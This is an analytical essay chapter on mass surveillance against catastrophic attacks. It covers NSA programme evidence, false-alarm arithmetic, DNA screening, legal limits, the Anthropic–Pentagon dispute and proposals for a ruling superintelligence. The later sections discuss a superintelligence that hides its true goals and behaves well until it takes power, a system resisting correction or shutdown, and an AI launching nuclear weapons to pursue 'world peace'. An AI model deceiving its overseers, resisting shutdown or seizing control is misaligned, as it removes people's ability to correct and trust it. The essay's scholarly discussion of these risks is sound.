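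### What did the American programmes find?

The best public evidence on whether mass surveillance stops attacks comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could read classified files. In 2014 the board reached very different conclusions about two NSA programmes.

The first report covered the bulk collection of phone records. Every day, phone companies gave the NSA a list of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step beyond that. If every number led to 75 new ones, the last step alone would reach 75³ = 421,875 numbers.

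The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which these records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of no attack they had helped disrupt and no unknown plot they had directly helped uncover. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records sometimes gave investigators extra leads or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection, but they largely duplicated what the FBI could collect itself.

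Officials had earlier made the NSA's programmes sound much more effective. In 2013 they said the programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other events, but the agency's director, Keith Alexander, later told senators that the phone records had been decisive in only one or perhaps two. Anyone who claims that surveillance prevented an attack therefore needs to specify which programme made the difference and what would have happened without it.

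Two of the Board's five members dissented from parts of the report. One, Rachel Brand, argued that the value of such a programme can't depend only on whether it has already stopped an attack. This is fair, because a programme might be useful against a rare plot that hasn't happened yet. It might also slow down plotters who avoid phones because they fear the NSA, a benefit that no count of arrests would include. But the same argument could justify almost any surveillance, so it should be backed by some evidence that the programme would work when needed.

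The Board's second report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), was much more favourable. Under Section 702, the NSA may target only foreigners outside the United States, but it can collect the contents of their emails, calls and other messages, including those they exchange with Americans. In about 30 of the cases the Board reviewed, information collected under Section 702 first led investigators to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. The cases led to well over 100 arrests.

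The Washington Times (2014) reported that the programme had stopped about 15 plots in the United States and 40 in other countries. This overstates the result, because the Board was counting cases with and without an American connection, and some produced only a warning or an unfinished investigation. The programme did have some clear successes. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted a message from Najibullah Zazi, a man in the United States who wanted advice on making explosives. The FBI identified Zazi and prevented a plan to bomb the New York subway.

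Section 702 collects a huge amount of information, but analysts must have a reason to choose each target, so it isn't mass surveillance in the sense of monitoring a whole population. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought it unsurprising that this kind of surveillance was useful. Section 702's success is therefore weak evidence that monitoring everyone would work.

The smaller programme that later replaced bulk collection of phone records did no better. Between 2015 and 2019, it cost about $100 million and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a report on the programme that terrorists had increasingly moved to chat apps and encrypted messages. The phone records would probably have been of little use however well the NSA analysed them.

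Even the more successful programme, Section 702, has lost political support. In June 2026 the House of Representatives failed to pass a short extension of it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that the effort failed "in bipartisan fashion". CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) noted disagreement about what a lapse would mean in practice. But the vote shows that a legislature can still refuse to renew a power that intelligence agencies consider vital.

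### Why most alarms would be false

People plotting attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. In a country of 300 million people with 1,000 plotters, software that flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Only about one in 300 people flagged would be a plotter.

In general, let *p* be the share of people who are plotters, *s* the share of plotters the software catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

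*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When plotters are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of plotters caught. Catching all 1,000 plotters instead of 990 would still leave about one correct flag in 300. Reducing false alarms would help much more:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 in 304 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 in 31 |
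| 0.001% | 3,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.0001% | 300 | 3 in 4 |

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the state does next. If investigators spent 20 hours on each of the 300,000 alarms, the work would take about 3,300 people working full time for a year, which a large country could afford. If the police arrested everyone flagged, they would lock up about 300 innocent people for each plotter, three times the ratio that Bostrom thought a frightened public might accept.

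The example also assumes that the software judges each person only once, whereas a Panopticon would do so continuously. If it judged everyone daily and made independent mistakes each day, the chance of flagging a particular innocent person at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%, which amounts to about 92 million people. Investigating every alarm for 20 hours would take about 1.2 million people.

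The same calculation helps explain why Section 702 did better than bulk collection. Suppose investigators start with 10,000 people who have some connection to known terrorists, and 100 of them are plotters. The same software would flag 99 of the plotters and about 10 innocent people, so about 91% of its flags would be right. The software is no more accurate than before, but investigators have used other evidence to choose a group in which plotters are much more common.

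### What can better AI change?

Better AI could reduce false alarms by analyzing more evidence. A phone record shows only that two people spoke, while a language model could analyze their messages and detect that they were discussing a film. AI could also check each alarm a second time before a person saw it. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 980 plotters and 300 innocent people would still be flagged, so about three-quarters of the flags would be correct.

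It is difficult to make the two checks independent. A novelist researching a bombing may look suspicious to both for the same reasons. If the second check cleared only 90% of the innocent people flagged by the first, 30,000 would remain flagged, and one flag in 32 would be correct. The second check works best when it uses a different kind of evidence. For example, investigators might seek a warrant to search someone's home instead of having another model reread the same messages.

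Some preparations for an attack are also much easier to recognise than others. Few innocent people grow dangerous viruses at home, so a system that recognised the necessary equipment might raise few false alarms. But if anyone could make a bomb from everyday materials, as in Bostrom's story, the preparations could look like ordinary household repairs. False alarms would therefore be most common with the weapons that give the strongest reason to watch everyone.

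A government could fairly easily measure how often software for detecting plotters raises false alarms, because there are plenty of innocent people to test it on. But to be 95% confident that the software misses no more than 1% of plotters, the government would need to test it on about 300 known plotters without a single miss, and better AI can't supply those past cases. Future plotters might also behave differently, especially once they learned what the software looked for.

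Even a detector that really caught 99% of the 1,000 plotters would miss ten. Suppose each plotter has a 10% chance of success if nobody intervenes, and the police stop every plotter it flags. The expected number of successful attacks would fall from 100 to one. That would be an enormous benefit if each attack destroyed a building or even a city. But the chance of at least one success would still be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the detector would offer little protection against a weapon that could end civilisation in a single attack.

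## Can strong surveillance be kept within limits?

Rulers could use a system built to detect plotters for other purposes too. Some researchers think a society could look for preparations for mass harm without giving anyone general power over its citizens, by having software search private data and report only an agreed kind of danger. Older limits, such as warrants and independent courts, instead restrict what officials may do with the information they can get.

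### Answering a question without seeing the data

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose without enabling misuse. Suppose a bar has to check its customers' ages. A driving licence proves a customer's age but also shows their name and address (the bundling problem). The bar could photograph the licence and use the picture for something else (the copying problem). A regulator could inspect the bar, but then somebody has to inspect the regulator (the problem of recursive oversight).

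Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components:

| Component | What it requires | In the age check |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever does the calculation can't read the data | The bar's scanner can't read the date of birth |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the data | The bar learns only "over 18" |
| Input verification | The data are genuine | The record carries the licensing office's digital signature |
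| Output verification | The calculation was correct | The customer's phone proves that it compared the dates properly |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change who learns what without the agreed permission | The bar can't start asking for addresses |

They argue that the three problems are less fundamental than they often appear, because newer cryptographic tools can reduce them. Secure computation, for example, lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. However, their examples are open research, energy management and credit scoring, where mistakes do much less harm than failing to detect someone who is preparing a pandemic.

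### Screening DNA orders without reading them

DNA screening is a more relevant example. A drug company doesn't want outsiders to see its unreleased product, and a public list of every dangerous sequence could help attackers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders while keeping them private. Its designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption.

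SecureDNA relies on "oblivious hashing". A hash is a kind of fingerprint for data, and "oblivious" means that the computers helping to make the fingerprint can't tell what it belongs to. In outline, the method works like this:

1. A laboratory sends its order to a DNA company, which has to read the order to make the DNA.
2. The company's software cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces. If each piece is 30 letters long, an order of 1,000 letters gives 971 pieces.
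3. The software turns each piece *x* into a number H(*x*), raises it to a random power *r*, and sends H(*x*)ʳ to the organisations that hold a secret key *k*. Because *r* is random, they can't tell what *x* was.
4. The key holders raise this number to the power *k* and send it back. The software then removes *r*, which leaves H(*x*)ᵏ.
5. The software sends H(*x*)ᵏ to a database of dangerous sequences hashed with the same key. If two hashes are equal, the order contains a listed sequence.

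Each key holder has only part of *k*. An organisation with the whole key could hash every known gene and compare the results with incoming orders, which would reveal most of what customers were buying.

The screener therefore learns which company is asking, roughly how much DNA it is checking and whether any piece matches. After a match, the DNA company can hold the order and ask who the customer is and why they want the sequence. A laboratory with permission to study that germ could show a certificate and receive the DNA it ordered. The police need to hear about the order only if the customer has no good explanation.

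Baum and colleagues report a negligible false alarm rate, a great advantage when nearly all customers are innocent. Privacy still depends on the software working as its designers intended, so it helps that SecureDNA has published its source code, which allows outside scrutiny such as *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025).

Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a "zero-knowledge" check, which proves a claim without revealing anything else. The inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another, its owner would secretly preload those detectors with 700 and 550. Every detector would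 then read 1,000, so the inspectors would learn nothing about the design. A fake would produce uneven readings. The inspectors would choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead, so that the owner couldn't load a set to suit a fake.

Nielsen mentions both ideas as promising steps towards surveillance whose limits come from technology or the laws of nature. He wants such limits because relying on trusted authorities creates "a single point of failure", but he doesn't think this kind of surveillance is possible in general "with current understanding".

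One reason is that DNA screening is an unusually precise task, since software can check whether a sequence is on a list. No list could settle whether a person is planning mass murder, so a model would have to interpret the person's messages and movements, and an officer would then have to look at the private data to judge whether the alarm was right. Encryption could protect people the model never flagged, but not the 300,000 innocent people flagged by mistake in the earlier example.

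### Watching materials instead of people

Governments already limit nuclear terrorism mainly by monitoring nuclear materials. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, the leading American nuclear weapons designer, knew of a bomb "so simple" that he didn't want to describe it. After Taylor's comments appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. They still lacked the nuclear material, which governments control fairly well. Controlling it requires inspecting nuclear plants, but it doesn't require reading physics students' emails.

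Watching fewer people also means fewer false alarms. If the system that wrongly flagged 300,000 people checked only 10,000 laboratories that order DNA, it would wrongly flag ten at the same 0.1% error rate.

This approach fails when attackers can use everyday materials, as Bostrom's easy bomb illustrates. It is also weak against computer attacks, because an ordinary laptop may be enough to carry one out. It works fairly well for synthetic DNA for now, but will work less well if many people own machines that make DNA. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but owners might remove it.

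### Warrants, expiry dates and watchdogs

To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they have good reason to search a particular person or place. Requiring warrants is a strong barrier to mass surveillance, because nobody can show good reason to suspect a whole population. However, many surveillance laws don't require them.

Surveillance under Section 702 requires no warrant, even though it routinely picks up Americans' messages, as McKinney (2026) notes in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The FBI can then search the collected data for a particular American. Court records released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed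 in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote.

Section 702 also has a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but not in June 2026. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The law expired on June 12, after the failed House vote.

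Surveillance under Section 702 didn't stop when the law expired. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court approves the collection once a year, and it may continue until that approval runs out. Companies must still hand over messages, although some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court. The government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from Section 702, so there is strong pressure to restore the law. Critics want deeper changes. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

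Oversight bodies can find abuses that the public can't see, but they need some protection from the officials they oversee. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had found bulk phone records to be of little use, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. The one remaining member could not issue new reports in the board's name.

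### Europe's rules on facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, limits one surveillance technology directly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, including live facial recognition, except for three purposes:

- finding particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
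- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, police can use the technology only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They also need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they can start without approval, but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

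These rules are stricter than Britain's, but they leave large gaps. The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently than live searches, although a government with enough cameras could use recordings to trace almost anyone's movements. It also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The terrorism exception is reasonable while attacks are rare. If many people could make a weapon of mass destruction, a government could plausibly claim that a genuine threat existed nearly all the time. The exception would then cover far more surveillance without any change in its wording.

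### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how well refusing works.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

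Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. This didn't fully answer Anthropic's concern, because agencies can buy some personal data from brokers and an AI system could use it to build detailed profiles of many Americans without anyone breaking the law.

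On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

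Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such sweeping penalties. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and were discussing work with its Mythos model.

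The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently under the other law. In an April order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, but on September 25 they upheld it by two votes to one. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

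On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar decisions three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

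The disputed limit was weak, whoever wins the case. Judge Lin's order describes it as "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if officials had used Claude to watch Americans. It also couldn't change or shut down a model after delivery. It could have trained a later model to refuse such work, but Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear something like that.

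Stronger limits also face a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a product it has supplied. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a good reason for legislators to set the limits themselves, but a weaker reason to punish a company that openly declines to sell.

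Competition weakens suppliers' limits further. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. If five companies could each do the work and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 33% (0.8⁵). A government that could run a good enough open-weight model would not need any of them to agree.

### Letting citizens watch the watchers

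David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society* proposes a different remedy. Brin asks readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city. He doubts privacy laws will stop powerful people from watching everyone else, but thinks citizens can at least hold them accountable by watching back.

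Citizens can help hold the state to account by recording what its officers do. In May 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police at first described Floyd's death as a "medical incident", but a jury later convicted Chauvin of murder.

Recordings under police control seem to do less to restrain officers. In 2019, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported no detectable effect on the use of force in their randomised trial of body cameras, which included more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C. The trial covered only one police force, but it suggests that officials don't necessarily behave better because a camera is running.

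The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual transparency ignores differences in power. A police officer who learns something about a citizen can arrest them, a power the citizen lacks. Brin's city would also help stalkers. Citizens couldn't inspect everything, since publishing a list of dangerous DNA sequences or the names of current suspects would help attackers. A more practical version might keep the data private but publish records of how often officials searched it, for what purpose and with what result.

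### New purposes, emergencies and updates

All these limits have to hold when officials find new uses for a system. With Covid-19 apps, limits built into the design held up better than a promise. Singapore's government promised to use data from its app, TraceTogether, only to trace infections. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. Many European countries used a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes and checked for matches themselves. The police couldn't demand a central record of people's meetings because none existed.

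Privacy-preserving searches can still be extended to new targets. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos that people uploaded to iCloud with hashes of known child abuse images. Cryptography would have hidden photos that didn't match from Apple, much as SecureDNA hides orders. Critics feared that governments would force Apple to search for political images too, and users wouldn't have been able to tell from the hashes whether it was doing so. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but abandoned the plan in December 2022.

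A secret list of dangerous DNA has the same weakness. A government could add the genes that let yeast make opioids, and a defence against pandemics would become a tool of drug enforcement. Flow governance matters most here. Several independent bodies could check each addition, and the public could at least see how many sequences were on the list and which kinds of threat they covered.

Emergencies strain legal limits more than technical ones, because judges are reluctant to overrule a government during a crisis. When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the department's choice of AI technology "during an active military conflict". Encryption works as well in war as in peacetime, though a frightened legislature can order a company to remove it.

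Control of software updates may be the hardest problem, because a government that had it could weaken a device's security without asking the manufacturer. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software that would disable some of the security on a dead terrorist's iPhone. It dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the FBI could force Apple to do this. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after the government demanded access to encrypted data.

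One safeguard is to make devices accept only updates that several independent bodies have signed. If five bodies must all sign, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance of a bad update is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if one government can command all five, the chance is about the same as with a single body. Putting some of them in other countries would help, although any of them could then block an urgent update, such as one that adds a newly discovered virus to the DNA list.

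Signatures also protect devices only while the devices check them, and a determined government could replace the devices. The harm it could then do depends on what the equipment can collect. A ruler who seized a DNA screening system could learn what laboratories were ordering, and a seized sewage monitor could show which germs were spreading. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would give the same ruler control of a camera and a microphone worn around every citizen's neck.

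## Would rule by a friendly superintelligence escape the dilemma?

Limits on surveillance can fail when rulers turn greedy, frightened or vengeful. Torres therefore proposed replacing human rulers with a superintelligence.

### Torres's supersingleton

Torres's dilemma is that the weapons that may push free states towards mass surveillance also weaken those states. Torres saw a "supersingleton" founded on a "post-singularity social contract" as the only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point". A singleton is Bostrom's term for a single supreme authority over the world that can prevent any challenge to itself. In a supersingleton, a friendly superintelligence, meaning one whose goals actually match human wellbeing, would hold that authority. "Post-singularity" means after machines have overtaken human intelligence.

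The contract is an updated version of Hobbes's bargain, in which people obey a ruler in return for protection. States struggle to provide that protection when attackers can strike across borders. A superintelligence that governed the whole world would have jurisdiction everywhere, and it could analyse far more information than any police force.

A superintelligence might also be safer to trust with private data than a human official, who might use it to blackmail someone or win an election. Torres suggested in Nautilus that people wouldn't have to worry constantly about such abuse if a superintelligence governed like a "Philosopher King", Plato's wise and disinterested ruler.

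In the essay, Torres put all this tentatively, calling it "a fantastical proposal", admitting that AI already causes problems in the justice system, and allowing that somebody may think of something better. The podcast interview *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* has a segment on why anyone would advocate something so fantastical, and another on whether an anti-technology solution would be any more fantastical than a benevolent AI.

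Torres has since criticized people who hope for this kind of rescue. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) quotes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who thought that getting AI right would make other risks "much more manageable". Torres called this about as literal a *deus ex machina* as one can get, although the supersingleton rests on much the same hope. In *Against longtermism*, Torres describes being a "former longtermist", someone who once gave the far future overriding importance. Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's view that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans.

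In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) is also "quite skeptical" of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and calls one prominent scenario "mostly sci-fi speculation". These later works don't revisit the 2019 argument step by step, so it is unclear which steps Torres would now reject.

### Bostrom's alternative keeps people in charge

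Bostrom looks to human institutions for similar protection. National police forces would watch for plotters, and what he calls effective global governance would deal with conflicts between states. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, a global authority could order every state to dismantle it, send inspectors, and perhaps keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case anyone cheated.

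This authority could be a group of strong international institutions, or one superpower dominant enough to impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could let states go on disagreeing about most other things. Bostrom notes that it could do this job without being fully legitimate, which is worrying.

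He also concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", because no rival country would remain to show that another system worked better. A world government might also arrive too late. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

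Still, human officials grow old, quarrel and sometimes refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024. A superintelligence would have none of these weaknesses, some of which have saved people from tyrants.

### Could anyone build it and check it?

Torres's proposal appeared in a book edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who now thinks the friendly superintelligence it depends on is impossible. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, argues that if AI can improve its own abilities, the control problem (an older name for alignment) has no solution. It compares a human controlling a superintelligence to an ant controlling the result of a football game. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* draws the same conclusion from Yampolskiy's earlier work.

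The comparison shows why control would be hard, but it doesn't prove it's impossible. Ants didn't design football players, whereas people would have some influence over what a superintelligence wanted. But they might get it badly wrong. In *Come For Us All*, Tangermann reports an example from Torres's later writing in which somebody tells a superintelligence to bring about world peace and it launches every nuclear weapon on the planet.

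Even if developers built a friendly superintelligence, they would have trouble knowing that they had. Keep the Future Human distinguishes between a system that behaves well and one that cares about what people want, much as an employee can follow every order without believing in the company's mission. The difference may matter little in a system that people can switch off, but it matters a great deal in a ruler, because a system with other goals would have a good reason to behave well until it was in charge. No test could fully reproduce control of the world, so developers could not be sure how the system would rule until it was in power.

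### Consent and removal

Hobbes imagined everyone agreeing with everyone else to accept a sovereign. It's hard to see how eight billion people could do that, and the company or government that built the first superintelligence might decide for them. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* proposes drafting a constitution for superintelligence as an exercise. This would let people argue about the terms early, but it wouldn't mean they had consented to them.

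Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a much more modest institution than Torres's. A superintelligence would have one limited task, such as watching for existential risks. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and would have to renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He still finds problems with all six of his requirements, and considers the first four in this table structural:

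| Requirement | Problem | Could anything fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the reasons for its decisions | Only new political theory |
| Non-domination | It could interfere with people at will | Only new political theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them) | It does nearly everything better, so it keeps gaining powers | Perhaps firm legal limits |
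| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Perhaps several systems that check each other |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Perhaps better tools for understanding AI |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It must accept limits it could overcome | Unknown |

Central banks show why the gap in ability matters. They are undemocratic and often hard to understand, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and help choose the next one. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that these checks would all weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work for themselves.

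Removing a superintelligence from power would be harder still. In an emergency, Rome could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after 16 days. Rost thinks this worked partly because other Romans could punish a dictator who stayed on. A superintelligence might agree to step down, perhaps because it valued people's trust, but then citizens would depend on its choice.

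If a few officials could switch off the superintelligence, an attacker would only have to bribe or threaten them to remove the whole world's protection. If switching it off required most governments to agree, they might act too late to stop a superintelligence that had turned dangerous.

One could object that Rost's result is circular because he takes his requirements from democratic theory and then applies them to an undemocratic ruler. He replies that existing unelected bodies get mixed results on the same tests. This is a fair answer, but it won't persuade somebody who thinks the alternative is extinction. Such a person could accept every problem in the table in order to survive, so a lot depends on whether people could survive without accepting those problems.

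### The years before it exists

A supersingleton can't protect anyone until it is built, and the rush to build it could itself be deadly. Torres (2019) warned in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* that an AI arms race would almost certainly weaken safety precautions, and that human annihilation could be the default outcome if nobody had solved the control problem in time.

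Waiting is also risky, since attackers could strike in the meantime. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of turning out disastrously, and that ten more years of safety work would halve this to 10%. If the risk of a devastating attack is 0.5% a year, waiting adds a risk of about 5% over the decade. The total chance of disaster is then about 14%, so waiting is better. If the risk of attack is 5% a year, the total rises to about 46%, and it's better to hurry.

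These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that hurrying is justified only if the risk of attack is very high. No small group has ever come close to devastating civilisation, so an annual risk of 5% is hard to believe at present. Even if the risk grew that large, other defences might reduce it with fewer downsides than hurrying. DNA screening, secure software and cleaner air would be useful during the wait, whether or not anyone ever built the supersingleton.

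### Would this still be the rule of law?

In some ways a ruling superintelligence could enforce the law better than any state has. It could publish clear rules, apply them equally to rich and poor, and catch nearly everyone who broke them. But the rule of law also requires independent courts that can bind the ruler. A human court could declare one of the superintelligence's acts illegal, but the judgment would take effect only if the superintelligence chose to obey it.

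Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power goes unused. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree, and so would be anyone ruled by a friendly superintelligence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a supersingleton would be a despotic Leviathan, however good its intentions, because no society could grow strong enough to check it.

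Torres's proposal might therefore end the war of all against all that Hobbes feared, but it would replace liberal institutions rather than save them. Some people would reasonably prefer a kind despot to repeated catastrophes.

### The case for keeping elections and markets

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib, makes nearly the opposite case. It argues that markets and democracy are the best way to govern even a future with very powerful AI and settlements in space. By democracy they mean both elections and structures such as the separation of powers.

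Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting errors bears most directly on Torres. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, so they don't need to know the best policy in advance. This way of correcting errors becomes more valuable as the future gets harder to predict. A designer who hands power to a superintelligence has to foresee far more, and Goldstein and Salib say policy can't rest on the assumption of a "perfect AI overlord".

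They also think people who predict disaster tend to underrate institutions. Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of capital, and expected a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Democracies responded by creating welfare states and breaking up companies such as Standard Oil. Nobody could have predicted the details, but institutions found solutions as they went along.

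Democracy also gives leaders a selfish reason to treat people well. A leader who needs the support of about half the voters can't afford to bribe each of them. It's cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and research. A supersingleton wouldn't need anyone's support, so people would get these things only as long as its values led it to provide them.

Goldstein and Salib compare two strategies using made-up numbers. In one, a small group with good morals tries to seize power for good. It has a 20% chance of success, and success would achieve 50% of the value of the best possible future, so the expected value is 10%. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to survive but achieve only 45% of that value, which is still a much higher expected value.

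If Bostrom's hypothesis is correct, we cannot assume that liberal institutions are certain to survive. With the other numbers unchanged, the liberal strategy remains better unless its chance of survival falls below about 22% (0.10 ÷ 0.45). The comparison therefore favours liberal institutions even if they face considerable danger, but not if devastation is almost certain without drastic change.

### Attacks that leave no second chance

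A society can correct its errors only if enough of its people and institutions survive them. After September 11, the American government made airlines strengthen their cockpit doors, and no hijacker has since flown an airliner into an American building. A democracy could learn similarly from a computer attack or a small outbreak, but not from a disease that killed nearly everyone.

Goldstein and Salib don't really address this case. They mention the vulnerable world hypothesis only as a reason why rulers might fear their citizens and so need to make credible promises to share wealth. They also say that harmful side effects "almost never" reach everyone everywhere, which is true of car crashes, but contagious disease is an exception. The crisis Marx predicted would also have unfolded over decades, with many chances to change course. In addition, people can look back only on the dangers they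 survived.

Democracies can prevent disasters that haven't happened yet, but voters give them little reward for doing so. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. This is a problem for a theory in which voters mainly react to bad outcomes. The problem is less serious if smaller attacks come first and frighten people into preparing for bigger ones.

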